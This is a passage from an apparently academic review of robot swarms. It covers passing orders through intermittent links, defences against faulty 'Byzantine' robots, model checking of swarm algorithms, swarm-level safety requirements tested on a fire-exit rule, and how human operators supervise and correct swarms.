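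That is encouraging for robots that lose only occasional messages. If losses are independent, an order sent five times fails to arrive about one time in 400. But C and D lose every message for 20 minutes, so repetition doesn't help them. The *EgoSwarm* test also covered updates from neighbouring robots during a task, not a change of goal.

*FlyKites* (2025) and *BodyGuards* (2026) let robots go out of contact and schedule meetings between them instead. Each robot talks only to its two neighbours in a ring. Whenever two robots meet, they agree on their next meeting, and some robots also return to the operator. Robots could pass on a cancellation at these meetings as well as maps. If the news travels both ways around a ring of six and each step takes ten minutes, it reaches the farthest robot, three meetings away, after half an hour. That is slow, but the operator can work out the delay in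 advance and set the new order to start after it. The calculation would be wrong if a robot missed a meeting.

Other teams pass a leader's instructions from robot to robot, which is risky if a robot along the way has a link that works only some of the time. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) describes robots that build backup paths to the leader and use them to detect such faults on the original paths. The method is meant to keep position information accurate while the robots hold a formation. A newer position report soon replaces a late one, but the operator may send a cancellation only once.

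### Robots that send false information

So far, every robot has passed on its records correctly. Researchers call a robot "Byzantine" if a fault or an attacker makes it behave differently from its design. In a common consensus method, each robot repeatedly averages its value with its neighbours' values. This method is especially vulnerable to Byzantine robots because one robot that never changes its value eventually pulls all the others to it. In 2020 simulations, Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo had 20 robots estimate what share of a floor was white. The true share was 75%, and a single robot that always reported zero added more than 10 percentage points to the typical error within 1,000 seconds.

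In the 2023 experiments, robots paid tokens to submit an estimate, and a program on the blockchain rewarded those whose estimates were close to the swarm's current value. Robots that kept sending outliers ran out of tokens and lost their influence. In a test on a floor that was 25% white, nine of the 24 real robots always reported zero, yet the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. A plain average would have been about nine points too low. The method also worked with only eight robots in the same arena, where each was in contact with an average of 0.24 others at a time. It is a little unfair to honest robots, though. In one simulated run, two honest robots that made poor early estimates earned far fewer tokens afterward.

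This defence relies on the swarm's current value being roughly right. Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, simulated a swarm of eight robots, four of them faulty from the start, and then added only honest ones. The program accepted only estimates within 10 points of the current value. Once the faulty robots had driven that value towards zero, the program rejected the newcomers' correct reports of about 25%. Zakir and colleagues also programmed a subtler kind of faulty robot that reported nine points below the current value. The program accepted these reports, and the value fell step by step.

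A similar filter would protect orders badly, because when D learns that the operator has cancelled the search, D is the outlier and C would have reason to reject its message. Digital signatures work better. If only the operator's key can sign an order, a faulty robot can withhold a cancellation but not forge one. Signatures don't help with sightings, because a robot with a broken camera can correctly sign a report that block 9 is empty.

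Zakir and colleagues replaced the filter with a vote. Each robot submits a list of suspects, and the swarm removes any robot that appears on at least half the lists. Newcomers must contribute a set number of acceptable estimates before they can vote. In one set of simulations, 12 healthy robots faced a stream of faulty ones, with two more arriving for each robot removed. When newcomers could vote after one estimate, they helped vote out the healthy robots, and the faulty share reached 100%. When newcomers needed ten estimates, the faulty share reached 80% but fell below a third after the arrivals stopped. Runs with real robots showed a similar pattern. The probation period worked, but it was far from making the swarm safe, because most of the robots were faulty for part of the mission.

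These experiments protect a shared estimate, and the swarm's task never changes. Zakir and colleagues say that swarms generally lack a way to agree on new rules and switch to them at the same time. They suggest, but have not tested, a vote followed by a compulsory delay, during which the swarm or a human supervisor could reject a malicious change. For the flood team, a half-hour delay would also give a message passed round the ring time to reach C and D. But if the operator were cancelling the search because of a gas leak, the robots in range would have to stop at once, before the message had reached C and D.

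## Checking a swarm's collective behaviour before it is used

Even if every robot has the right order, the swarm may not carry it out, and an operator would rather find this out before deploying the robots in the flooded district. Most designers test a swarm in simulation or with real robots in a laboratory. Both methods show only what happened on particular runs, so they can miss a harmful behaviour that occurs only from a starting position nobody tried. Model checking covers every possible run, but only of a simplified model of the swarm.

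### Every run of a very small swarm

A model checker is a program that tests whether a model of a system satisfies a formula. The model lists the states the system can be in and the permitted moves between them. The formula, usually in temporal logic, describes how the system should behave. The program checks every run the model permits. If it finds a run that violates the formula, it outputs that run as a counterexample. Otherwise, the formula holds for the model.

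*On Formal Specification of Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems* (Winfield, Sa and colleagues, 2005) proposed applying this kind of logic to swarms. An engineer would specify each robot, combine the specifications, write down the desired collective behaviour and try to prove that the combination produces it. The paper's example is the alpha algorithm, which keeps a swarm together by radio. Each robot drives forward and counts the robots in range. If the count falls below a threshold, α, the robot turns round. When it has enough neighbours again, it turns left or right at random so that the swarm doesn't bunch up.

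In *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Dixon, Winfield and colleagues ran a model checker on this algorithm in 2012. Their robots moved on a small grid that wrapped around, so a robot that left at the top came back at the bottom. They checked whether $\Box\Diamond\,\mathit{connected}_i$ held for each robot $i$, which would mean that no robot loses contact for good.

The formula failed with three robots. In one counterexample, two neighbouring robots head north while the third, beside them, heads south. After one step the third robot is out of range, so it turns round and follows. Because all three drive at the same speed, it stays two squares behind forever. The other two still have each other as neighbours, so neither turns back. Dixon and colleagues then ran an ordinary simulator from the starting positions in their counterexamples and saw the same kinds of failure.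 The algorithm's designers already knew of this weakness and had written an improved version, called beta.

The swarm had to be tiny because each added robot multiplies the number of possible states. On a 5-by-5 grid, a robot can be in 25 places, face four ways and be in one of two modes, which makes 200 states. Two robots have $200^2 = 40{,}000$ joint states, three have 8 million, and six would have 64 trillion. Computer scientists call this growth the state explosion problem. Some of the three-robot checks took several hours.

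The result also depended on how the model treated time. Real robots have no shared clock, so Dixon and colleagues first let the robots move at different rates, and the formula failed even for two robots. But that model allowed one robot to take hundreds of steps while the other stood still. The formula still failed when the robots took turns, but it held for two robots when both moved at once. Dixon and colleagues concluded this was the most realistic version. The real robots drive at nearly the same speed and check their connections several times during each step, so two that lose contact react at almost the same moment.

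An engineer who changes the model after a failed check can explain away almost any failure. In this case, the change was based on a fact about the robots, and the three-robot failure still occurred in the revised model.

### Counting robots instead of tracking them

If the robots are identical, it often doesn't matter which of them is doing what. Suppose each of six identical flood robots is either searching or clearing debris. There are $2^6 = 64$ ways to assign the two activities, but the number of robots clearing debris can take only seven values, from zero to six. With two drones and four ground robots, the model needs a separate count for each kind, which gives $3 \times 5 = 15$ combinations.

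Konur, Dixon and Fisher, in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, used this method, called a counting abstraction, to model robots that collect food. Each robot is searching, grabbing food, carrying it home, returning without any, or resting. Tracking each of a hundred robots separately would give $5^{100}$ possible combinations of these activities, a number with 70 digits. Recording only how many robots are doing each activity reduces this to about 4.6 million. The full model is larger because it also tracks time and energy, but a computer can handle it.

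Konur and colleagues used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, which calculates how likely a property is to hold in a model where each move has a probability. They found that a swarm of 100 robots gained energy if a searching robot's chance of finding food at each step was above 0.5, and lost energy if it was lower. They also verified that swarms of 100 to 500 robots, starting with 2 million units of energy, always had at least 1.9 million units during the run as food became scarcer.

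Some of their probabilities are easy to misread. PRISM calculated a 0.59 probability that a swarm's energy would stay at or above its starting level after the first 2,000 seconds. But the calculation covered swarms of 100 to 500 robots and every chance of finding food from 0 to 1, so the probability for a particular swarm could be close to 0 or 1.

The method also replaces chance with averages. If 20 robots are searching and each has a 10% chance of finding food, the model moves two from searching to grabbing. It rounds fractions to the nearest whole number, so with four searching robots the average of 0.4 would become zero, and none would find food at that step. This matters little for hundreds of robots but could badly distort a model of six.

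A model that only counts robots also leaves out their positions, and Konur and colleagues left out the time robots spend avoiding one another. Krieger and Billeter's team of 12 real robots steadily lost energy, possibly because of crowding. A model without avoidance could not have predicted that loss.

### Proofs for swarms of any size

A proof about the behaviour of six robots may no longer apply when one breaks down or somebody adds a seventh. In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio imagine ten flying robots that hold a formation until an eleventh joins and the formation breaks up. Since swarm size has no upper limit, nobody can check every size in turn.

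Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, get round this by modelling only as many robots in full detail as the formula refers to. One abstract robot replaces all the others. It records which states contain at least one of them, but not how many. When one of these robots leaves a state, the model allows both for the state now being empty and for other robots still being in it.

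The abstract model can therefore do everything that a real swarm of any size can do, and perhaps more. If the formula holds for the model, it holds for every size of swarm, but if it fails, the failure might be one that no real swarm could produce. The program then looks for a cutoff, a size at which a real swarm can do everything the abstract model does. The result is the same for every swarm larger than the cutoff as for the swarm at the cutoff, so the program only has to check sizes up to that point.

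Kouvaros and Lomuscio tried this on the alpha algorithm with a threshold of two neighbours and a 5-by-5 grid. The program took about nine minutes to find a cutoff of three robots and another 15 seconds to show that a swarm of three fails. The algorithm therefore fails for every swarm of three or more. When they checked larger swarms directly, the program ran out of time at seven robots.

"Fails" means that at least one possible run goes wrong, not that large swarms usually lose robots. The grid has only 25 squares and the model has no collision avoidance, so at least two robots in a swarm of 26 would share a square. The proof covers such swarms even though nobody could build them, and it leaves out the collisions that would matter in a crowded swarm.

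The search for a cutoff may also never end. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013), which describes an earlier version of the technique, already states that a cutoff might not exist. The general problem is undecidable, meaning no program can settle every case. In *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring*, Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues (2017) showed that when robots on a ring of any length all move together, a program can always decide whether they avoid forbidden situations, but not when each robot moves in its own time. Sangnier and colleagues add that hand-written proofs for these algorithms have often contained errors.

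Some behaviours appear only in a large enough swarm. *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* defines an emergence threshold for such a behaviour, meaning that it always occurs in swarms of that size or larger. The paper's procedure finds a threshold whenever one exists, though not necessarily the lowest. Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied the procedure to the beta algorithm. If the threshold were five, an operator would know that a flood team of six could lose one robot and still be covered by the proof.

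More recent work removes some of the simplifications. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano extended proofs that hold for swarms of any size to robots that act at random and to swarms with several kinds of robot. Their 2022 paper applies the method to food collection and to robots moving along a track, but this method can't settle every case either. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) replaces the grid with continuous movement. In its experiments, one of two theoretically equivalent models took far more computation than the other, and proofs became harder when the robots could start from a wider range of positions.

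### Safety requirements for the whole swarm

All these methods need a property to check. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *AERoS* that robot safety standards cover each machine individually and not what a group does together. Their process, also called AERoS, adapts earlier machine-learning guidance to swarms. Its six stages are setting the scope, writing safety requirements, deciding what data the tests need, designing the behaviour, verifying it, and deploying the robots. Engineers return to earlier stages when they find a problem.

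The example is a swarm that stores and fetches coats at public events. Many of its requirements are limits on the whole swarm:

- fewer than one collision a day at more than 0.5 metres per second when nothing is faulty, and fewer than two when something is;
- fewer than 10% of the robots standing still for over 10 seconds outside the delivery area;
- less than a 10% rise in the number standing still when half the robots have lost half their wheel motors.

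Partial faults should have their own requirement. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes Winfield and Nembrini's study of the alpha algorithm, in which a partly broken robot did more harm than one that had failed completely. Its wheels had stopped but everything else worked, and it held the swarm in place, probably because the other robots still counted it as a neighbour.

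A percentage limit can have a different effect in a small swarm than in a large one. The 10% limit allows nine robots to stand still in a swarm of 100, but none in a swarm of five.

A list like this can also miss the danger it is meant to prevent. *AERoS* names blocked paths as a hazard, but none of its example requirements mentions a fire exit. A robot that kept moving back and forth in front of the exit could block it without ever counting as standing still.

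### Five robots and a fire exit

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, added a rule about the exit and tested it. Five round robots, each 25 centimetres across, had to fetch three carriers in a square room 3.7 metres wide. They started in a delivery area along the right-hand wall. The fire exit was in the bottom left corner, behind a red zone of 85 by 185 centimetres, which was surrounded by an amber zone 50 centimetres wide. No robot was allowed to enter the red zone, and only one at a time could enter the amber zone. The 10% limit on robots standing still also applied.

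Each robot wandered at random until it found a carrier. It then drove underneath, lifted the carrier and wandered on until it reached the delivery area. It steered away from walls and other robots. Its program did not refer to the exit. In the physical trials, tape on the floor marked the zones for observers but had no effect on the robots.

The formal model, which adapts an approach from Konur, Dixon and Fisher (2012), *Analysing Robot Swarm Behaviour via Probabilistic Model Checking*, has six states. A robot is searching, picking up or dropping off, and each of these has a matching state for avoiding an obstacle. If $P_a$ is the probability of meeting an obstacle and $P_s$ the probability of finding a carrier, a searching robot moves to picking up with probability

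$$(1-P_a)\,P_s.$$

With $P_a = 0.3$ and $P_s = 0.1$, for example, the probability is 0.07 at each step. The robot has to avoid something with probability 0.3 and otherwise carries on searching. The model records only how many robots are in each of the six states, which reduces the $6^5 = 7{,}776$ arrangements of five robots to 252.

None of the six states records where a robot is, so this machine alone can't show whether a robot is blocking the exit. Abeywickrama and colleagues got the robots' positions from simulations. They ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator with perfect object detection, and 10 in a detailed one that modelled friction, collisions and noise. Each trial lasted 200 seconds. They averaged the results, marked the moments when a robot was in a forbidden zone and passed the data to PRISM. From the simple simulator's data, PRISM produced a counterexample in which a robot was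 in the red zone at step 11 of 200.

Finally, they ran five trials with real robots, using the same control code as in the detailed simulator. Overhead cameras tracked the robots. The rule about the exit failed here too, and by more than the detailed simulator had predicted:

| Average time in a 200-second trial | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
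| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| One robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

An engineer who inspected a single robot would have found no fault, because each robot followed its program. The rule about the exit was only in the swarm's specification, so somebody had to test the swarm against it.

The failure was fairly easy to predict, though. The red zone covers about 11.5% of the floor. If five robots were spread evenly and moved independently, all of them would be outside it about 54% of the time ($0.885^5$), so at least one would be inside for about 91 of the 200 seconds. The figure for the real robots was lower, at 73 seconds, perhaps partly because they started on the far side of the room. The study is therefore better evidence that the method works from start to finish than that it finds unexpected failures.

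### How much the agreement is worth

Abeywickrama and colleagues stress that the swarm broke the rule in both simulators and on the real robots. A developer needs good evidence before paying to redesign a system, and a bug in one simulator could cause a failure there. The simple simulator had its own version of the robots' control program and much cruder physics, so the same bug is unlikely to explain all three results.

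The formal check adds less because PRISM's information about the zones came from the simulations, so its results were almost bound to match theirs. Averaging the trials first may also have hidden rare events. If a robot had blocked the exit in only one of the 1,000 trials, the average could have looked safe, even though an exhaustive search is supposed to catch such cases.

PRISM was more useful for another problem, which was that robots in the simple simulator spent more time avoiding things than searching, picking up or dropping off. Abeywickrama and colleagues worry that robots could keep dodging one another indefinitely, and plan to add random time limits to the avoidance states.

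The gap between simulation and reality is harder to measure than the table suggests. Five trials are very few when robots wander at random. The cameras also lost robots that were underneath carriers, once for nearly 23 seconds, and captured positions for only 79% to 90% of the recorded time. Still, all three figures were higher for the real robots, and the time with more than one robot in the amber zone was four times as long as in simulation.

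The size of the gap between the detailed simulation and the real robots doesn't affect whether the swarm passes a rule that forbids even one second in the red zone, but it would matter for a limit like those in *AERoS*. If the rule had allowed a robot in the red zone for up to 60 seconds per trial, the simulation's average would have passed and the real robots' average would have failed.

The proposed repair is to place a radio beacon at the exit and program the robots to keep away from it. Each robot would then have a signal to act on, whereas before there was only a rule for the swarm as a whole. Abeywickrama and colleagues had not yet tested this repair. A new check would also have to cover side effects, such as robots gathering at the edge of the area they avoid.

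### When the rule or the model is wrong

In engineering, verification establishes that a system meets its specification. Validation checks whether the system does what people need in its real setting. Model checking is a form of verification.

The exit rule shows how a rule can differ from its purpose. It forbids robots in the red zone but doesn't mention carriers. If a robot set a carrier down in front of the exit and drove off, the swarm would still comply, but people would struggle to get out. The rule is also stricter than it needs to be, since a robot that crosses the zone in a second breaks it without delaying anyone. Extra strictness is sensible in a safety rule, but the failure to cover carriers could get somebody hurt.

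Winfield and colleagues found a similar gap in their own work. One of their formulas requires every robot eventually to have at least $k$ neighbours at all times. With $k = 2$, six robots could split into two groups of three, drive off in opposite directions and still satisfy it. They explain that they wanted to demonstrate the approach, not to write a complete specification. That is fair for a first paper, but anyone who later reused the formula unchanged would have the same gap in their specification.

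*AERoS* tries to catch such gaps by checking the requirements before checking the robots. A specialist in safety-critical systems reviewed the cloakroom requirements, and the team tested all but one of them in a simulator. The specialist's review is the better safeguard, because a simulator can show that a rule is achievable but not that one is missing. Someone watching the simulation might notice an abandoned carrier, but the simple simulator in the cloakroom study removed carriers as soon as robots delivered them.

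The model can also differ from the world. Winfield and colleagues answer that the steps on their grid can be as small as an engineer likes, so a grid can represent smooth movement. This is right in principle, but smaller steps make the state explosion worse. Halving the step on Dixon and colleagues' 5-by-5 grid increases the number of positions from 25 to 100, and the number of states for three robots from 8 million to 512 million.

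Dixon and colleagues address the mismatch as part of their method. When a check fails, a person decides whether the algorithm or the model is at fault and corrects it. When a check succeeds, the engineer makes the model more realistic and repeats the check, until the model is close enough to the physical robots to be convincing. They also argue that their tiny swarms are demanding tests, because an algorithm that relies on neighbours has the fewest available when there are only two or three robots. That argument supports looking for faults in small swarms, but it doesn't show that a large swarm is safe if a small one passes, because crowding can cause new faults.

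Abeywickrama and colleagues go further, arguing that validation should produce a degree of confidence rather than a yes-or-no answer, because "fit for purpose" is partly subjective and the evidence depends on which tests somebody chose to run. *AERoS* therefore asks engineers to list the differences they expect between the tests and everyday use. This works well for a cloakroom, which a team can rebuild in a laboratory and test again. The flood team's engineers could rehearse in an empty street, but they couldn't reproduce the current, debris or frightened people of a real flood, so some of the differences on their list would remain untested until the robots were in the water.

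## What an operator can see and correct during a mission

Once the flood robots are in the water, the operator is the last person who can catch what the tests missed. Throughout the mission, the operator has to keep answering three questions:

- Are the robots doing their subtasks?
- Do the subtasks still add up to the objective?
- Does anyone still want the objective?

Robots can complete every subtask without achieving the human's goal, or after the goal has stopped mattering. At 11:00, the screen may correctly show that the robots have searched 30 of the 40 blocks. But if a family waded from block 31 into block 5 after a drone searched block 5 at 9:00, the robots can finish all 40 blocks without finding them. And if the hospital evacuates at noon, the robots may keep clearing its road, doing every subtask properly, when nobody needs it any more. A progress bar shows only whether the subtasks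 are done. To find out whether anyone still wants the road clear, the operator needs news from outside the team, such as a phone call from the hospital.

### Reading a swarm from its movements

An operator working with an orchestrator can read its task list. A swarm that follows local rules has no such list, so the operator has to work out what the robots are doing, and what a command would change, from their movements on a map. *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms* (Li, Nam and colleagues) cites earlier experiments in which people had trouble recognising a swarm's state, predicting the effect of a command and judging when to give it.

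Their own experiment shows how hard prediction is. Twenty-one people had to guide ten simulated robots round obstacles to a goal. They couldn't steer robots individually, so they wrote a sequence of behaviours for the whole group, such as flocking north and then gathering together, and set how long each would last. They could run a plan, look at the robots' paths and try again. With four minutes per map, people got all the robots to the goal on only about three quarters of the maps, even though the researchers had already removed the three hardest.

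Eleven of the participants could also enter just the durations and have a program find the best behaviours to fit them. They used it for about a quarter of their plans and did no better than the ten people without it. Li and colleagues suspect that the program looked unreliable. If the durations were too short to reach the goal, it returned the plan that ended closest to the goal, even when an obstacle lay in between, so it seemed to have overlooked the obstacle. Frequent users of the program did find shorter routes, but they had chosen to use it, so they may have been better at the task anyway.

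An operator's difficulties also depend on the kind of command. Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, sort commands by how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots. Drawing a search area takes the same effort for six robots as for sixty. Checking each robot's sightings takes effort proportional to the number of robots. Coordinating two robots pushing the same tree can take far more, because every correction to one may require a correction to the other.

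Commands to a whole swarm take the least effort, but Sycara and Lewis warn that they are also the least flexible, because designers have "baked in" most of the swarm's behaviour. In one of their experiments, 32 people helped a simulated swarm collect information that appeared at random places. In open areas, a simple algorithm written for the task did better than the people. But people who selected groups of robots and changed what those groups were doing beat the algorithm in cluttered areas, which it could not handle as well.

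### Correcting a swarm too early

Suppose an operator tells three robots to head north. They are in a row, and each can detect only the robots next to it. Because their compasses are poor, they set off in different directions. Every two seconds, each robot then changes its heading to the average of its own and its neighbours' headings. The errors shrink like this:

| Seconds after the command | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 |
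|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60° | 0° | −60° |
| 2 | 30° | 0° | −30° |
| 4 | 15° | 0° | −15° |
| 6 | 7.5° | 0° | −7.5° |

An operator who sees robot 1 heading far off course may resend the command immediately. But each robot then interprets the new command with a new error, and the averaging starts again. If the operator had waited six seconds, all three robots would have been within 8 degrees of north.

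In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012), Walker, Nunnally and colleagues introduced the term "neglect benevolence" for the benefit of leaving a swarm alone while it settles. Researchers who model independent robots usually assume instead that a robot does worse the longer the operator ignores it.

Walker and colleagues asked 21 people to guide 40 simulated robots around a 100-by-100-metre area to find coloured targets. The robots averaged their headings as in the example. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm could drive past targets without finding them. In some trials, commands took ten seconds to reach the robots, and the robots' positions took another ten to reach the screen. In others, the delay was the same, but the screen also showed where each robot would probably be when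 a command took effect.

| Condition | Commands given | Connectivity of the swarm | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Delay with predicted positions | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

Higher connectivity makes it harder for the swarm to split into separate groups. People who had to wait for results gave fewer commands, and their swarms held together better. They found significantly fewer targets than people with no delay when they had no prediction, and did about as well when they had one. The experiment is good evidence that frequent commands reduce a swarm's connectivity, but weaker evidence that waiting helps the mission, because the delay that made people wait also made the swarm harder to steer.

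Participants could also order the robots to close up if they were far apart and spread out if they were too close. People who did this after most of their heading commands kept the swarm together, but the robots ended up further from the headings they had been given. Walker and colleagues found that participants could do well whether they used this command early or late. The flood operator would have to decide whether keeping the robots together matters more than sending them in exactly the right direction.

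Li and colleagues report that researchers have since proved that neglect benevolence exists in every system that follows fixed linear rules, including this kind of averaging. They add that people can learn roughly when to switch a swarm's behaviour, but nearly always switch too early. A display could help by showing how far apart the robots' headings are and whether the gap is closing. Waiting makes sense only for commands that steer the robots. If they are driving towards a gas leak, the operator should stop them at once, even if the result is untidy.

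### One commander and more than 100 robots

OFFSET, DARPA's programme on swarm tactics, ran the largest test of whether one person can supervise a swarm. Its exercises took place at army training sites built to look like towns, and the last one involved more than 100 ground and air vehicles. engineers.scot (2024) reports that Julie Adams, the computer scientist who led the workload study, compared the swarm commander to a quarterback. The commander chose a "play" and made small adjustments to it, but didn't drive the vehicles. Commanders reported their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes, and in the final exercise they also wore sensors.

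*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) uses an algorithm to estimate the commander's overall workload from five components. The estimate often crossed the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions. ZME Science describes the periods of overload as brief.

This is strong evidence that one person can direct a large swarm outdoors, at least with good training and a prepared set of plays. It is weaker evidence about whether that person would notice the swarm doing the wrong thing, since a commander can complete a mission without checking most of what the robots do.

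The commander probably did not work alone. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which also describes OFFSET exercises, lists five human roles. The commander set the objectives and changed the plan, while a swarm operator reported information and recommended tactics. The other roles were an engineer for the swarm's health, an operations officer and support staff in the field. Other teams may have divided the work differently, but a city that bought 100 flood robots after being told that one person could supervise them would probably need to hire several people.

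The number of robots can also change during a mission. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of drones flocking across a map. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewers had to name its colour and rate their workload. When a swarm had just shrunk by two drones, people tended to rate their workload the same as or higher than when the swarm had been the smaller size all along. An operator who loses two flood robots may therefore not find the work easier at first.

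The effect on the ratings was modest, and it faded after larger changes. Hunt and colleagues take this to mean that a large change resets the operator's state of mind, but they had predicted that larger changes would affect the ratings more. People were less accurate, however, when a swarm had just grown by eight drones or more.

The survey *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018) cites findings that people perform worse when their workload is very low as well as when it is very high. An operator who has had nothing to do for two hours may be slow to notice that the drones have stopped returning to block 5.

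### Fewer interventions

Many designers therefore try to ask for the operator's help only when it matters. Chen and colleagues tested their language-model system for chemical plants on 18 volunteers, three of whom had relevant professional expertise. Each volunteer worked through three increasingly difficult scenarios. Compared with planning by hand, using the system reduced the average number of interventions by 77%, from 3.49 to 0.79. The average quality score of the plans rose from 7.9 to 9.0, and the non-specialists planned in 48 seconds instead of 101.

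The results for stress are less clear than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports a 49% fall in "physiological stress", but in the body, 49% is the fall in workload that volunteers reported on a questionnaire, and stress fell by 11.2%. The body also reports an 11.5% fall in cognitive workload. This matches a drop from 2.6 to 2.3, which the text describes as a questionnaire result and a chart caption describes as a skin measurement. The volunteers probably did find the system easier to use, but the best estimate of the fall in stress is about 11%.

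It is also hard to tell whether an average of 0.79 interventions reflects good oversight or just less of it. With the system, the three specialists intervened 1.1 times on average and the non-specialists 0.3 times. The specialists' plans scored higher, at 9.8 compared with 9.0. Chen and colleagues think the non-specialists intervened less because they didn't know the field. Someone who doesn't know that foam is wrong for a particular fire, for example, has no reason to object to it. Three specialists are too few to prove much, but the result fits the researchers' other test, in which plan quality fell sharply without human confirmation.

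Measuring oversight by stress has the same weakness. The volunteers' heart rates and skin responses rose when the robots couldn't find what they needed and a person had to step in. A system that never asked for help would probably have kept them calmer, even if the fire was spreading.

The reduction may also be smaller in a busy mission. In the researchers' 11-minute simulation, one operator made 140 inputs for 41 tasks, or about 3.4 per task. If 3.49 and 0.79 are also averages per task, this rate is close to the 3.49 for planning by hand.

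A fairer test would include deliberate mistakes. Suppose five of the flood team's 100 subtasks are wrong. If fewer interventions meant a better score, an operator who approved everything without reading it would beat one who found and corrected all five mistakes. Researchers could report how many of the wrong subtasks operators caught and how many correct ones they changed.

### Two requests that cannot both be met

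An operator who intervenes can also make mistakes, such as asking for two things the team can't do at the same time. *HECTOR* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that detects some of these conflicts. The operator can add a mission, cancel one, change its deadline or priority, or assign particular robots to it. The planner then looks for a plan that meets all the requests. If there isn't one, it tells the operator which kind of limit the requests would break and which missions or robots are involved.

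In a simulation, 80 robots completed 32 tasks, made up of 482 subtasks, in about three minutes. At 140 seconds, the operator requested higher priority for task 30 and assigned ten robots of one type to task 27. The assignment would have left too few robots of that type for task 30. The program displayed the conflict and prompted the operator to choose between the two requests, and the operator chose the higher priority.

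This is better than choosing without telling the operator, as a program with a fixed ranking of requests would. The flood operator might assign all four ground robots to the hospital road and then ask for a ground robot to confirm a sighting in block 9 by 11:15. The original order left open whether people or the road came first. A warning would require the operator to decide, knowing what they would give up either way.

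But the planner can detect only requests that the robots cannot carry out together. Even if the hospital has been evacuated, "clear the hospital road" and "search block 12" are still compatible, so no warning appears. The simulation also doesn't show whether operators choose well when a warning appears. The planner made each new plan in less than a second, so in an emergency most of the delay would come from the person reading the warning.

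Wang and colleagues' planner also doesn't interrupt tasks that have started, even if the operator changes the priorities. When the operator asked for an urgent task at 15 seconds, a team already surveying an area finished its survey, and the planner formed other teams for the remaining work. The researchers argue that this keeps the robots' work safe and continuous. The rule is sensible when two robots are holding up a tree, but dangerous when robots are searching a building that is filling with gas. The flood operator would need separate commands for "don't start this" and "stop this now", and the interface should make clear which one a cancellation means.

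### What each display reveals

HECTOR's screen combines a map, a graph of which tasks must wait for others, and timelines for the teams and robots. Other systems add heat maps or monitors that compare the mission with its formula. Each would give the flood operator a different view of the team:

| Display | What it reveals about the team | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Map of positions | Where the robots are | Why a robot has stopped |
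| Task graph | Which tasks are holding up others | A necessary task that nobody listed |
| Timeline | Who is busy and what is running late | A finished search that missed somebody |
| Heat map | Where the team has spent its time | One robot with a broken camera |
| Run-time monitor | Whether events so far fit the formula | An event that no robot reported |

The task graph comes closest to explaining what the robots are doing. At the start of the HECTOR simulation, three of the five teams travelled to their work areas and then waited for other tasks to finish. On a map alone they might have looked broken, and an operator might have sent them somewhere else. The graph would show which tasks they were waiting for. But it doesn't show the reason for the plan, so a robot's task can fit clearly into the graph even when the robot is clearing the wrong street.

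A summary such as a heat map reduces the operator's workload by leaving out individual robots, but Hunt and colleagues note that operators often still need to see those robots to diagnose faults. The flood operator should therefore be able to select a block on the heat map and see which robot searched it, when, and with which camera.

Robots can also report their own problems to operators, as they did in simulated rescue missions that Sycara and Lewis describe. In one experiment, operators did worse when they saw requests for help one at a time, in order of arrival, than when they saw the whole list. In the next, repair times varied, and some operators were shown the quickest repair first. They recovered about as many robots as operators with the full list and missed fewer victims. A long list of broken robots may have distracted operators from looking for victims. These requests also help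 only if a robot can detect its own problem, and a robot clearing debris from the wrong street would not detect one.

Chen and colleagues' run-time monitor checks the team as a whole. Before the mission, a program turns the temporal-logic formula into an automaton. During the mission, the monitor tracks which states the automaton could be in, given everything the robots have reported. It then calculates the smallest number of steps from those states to one that counts as mission completion. This distance should fall to zero as the robots work. If it becomes infinite, the robots can no longer satisfy the formula.

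Suppose the flood formula requires a drone to survey each street before a ground robot enters it. If a ground robot enters too early, the distance becomes infinite and the operator finds out immediately. Neither robot's record would show a fault, because the ground robot has entered the street as instructed and the drone is on its way to survey it.

The monitor is much less useful for the hospital road, because Chen and colleagues' formulas, like the flood formula, require only that every observed event eventually gets a response. If a tree falls across the road, the distance rises to one step and stays there until a robot clears the tree, however long that takes. The monitor can therefore never report that this part of the formula has failed.

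The monitor also depends on the robots' reports. If no robot has seen the tree, the distance stays at zero. Chen and colleagues assume continuous communication, which the flood team doesn't have, so the operator would need to see how old each report is. Otherwise a robot that has been out of contact for 20 minutes looks the same on the screen as one that reported a second ago.

A display could show each objective with its reason, such as "keep the hospital road clear because ambulances use it", and prompt the operator every hour to confirm that the reason still applies. This would help the operator decide whether anyone still wants the objective, and make it easier to connect a call from the hospital with the right task. But if the prompts came too often, operators might start approving them without thinking.

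### What the operator of an armed swarm fixes in advance

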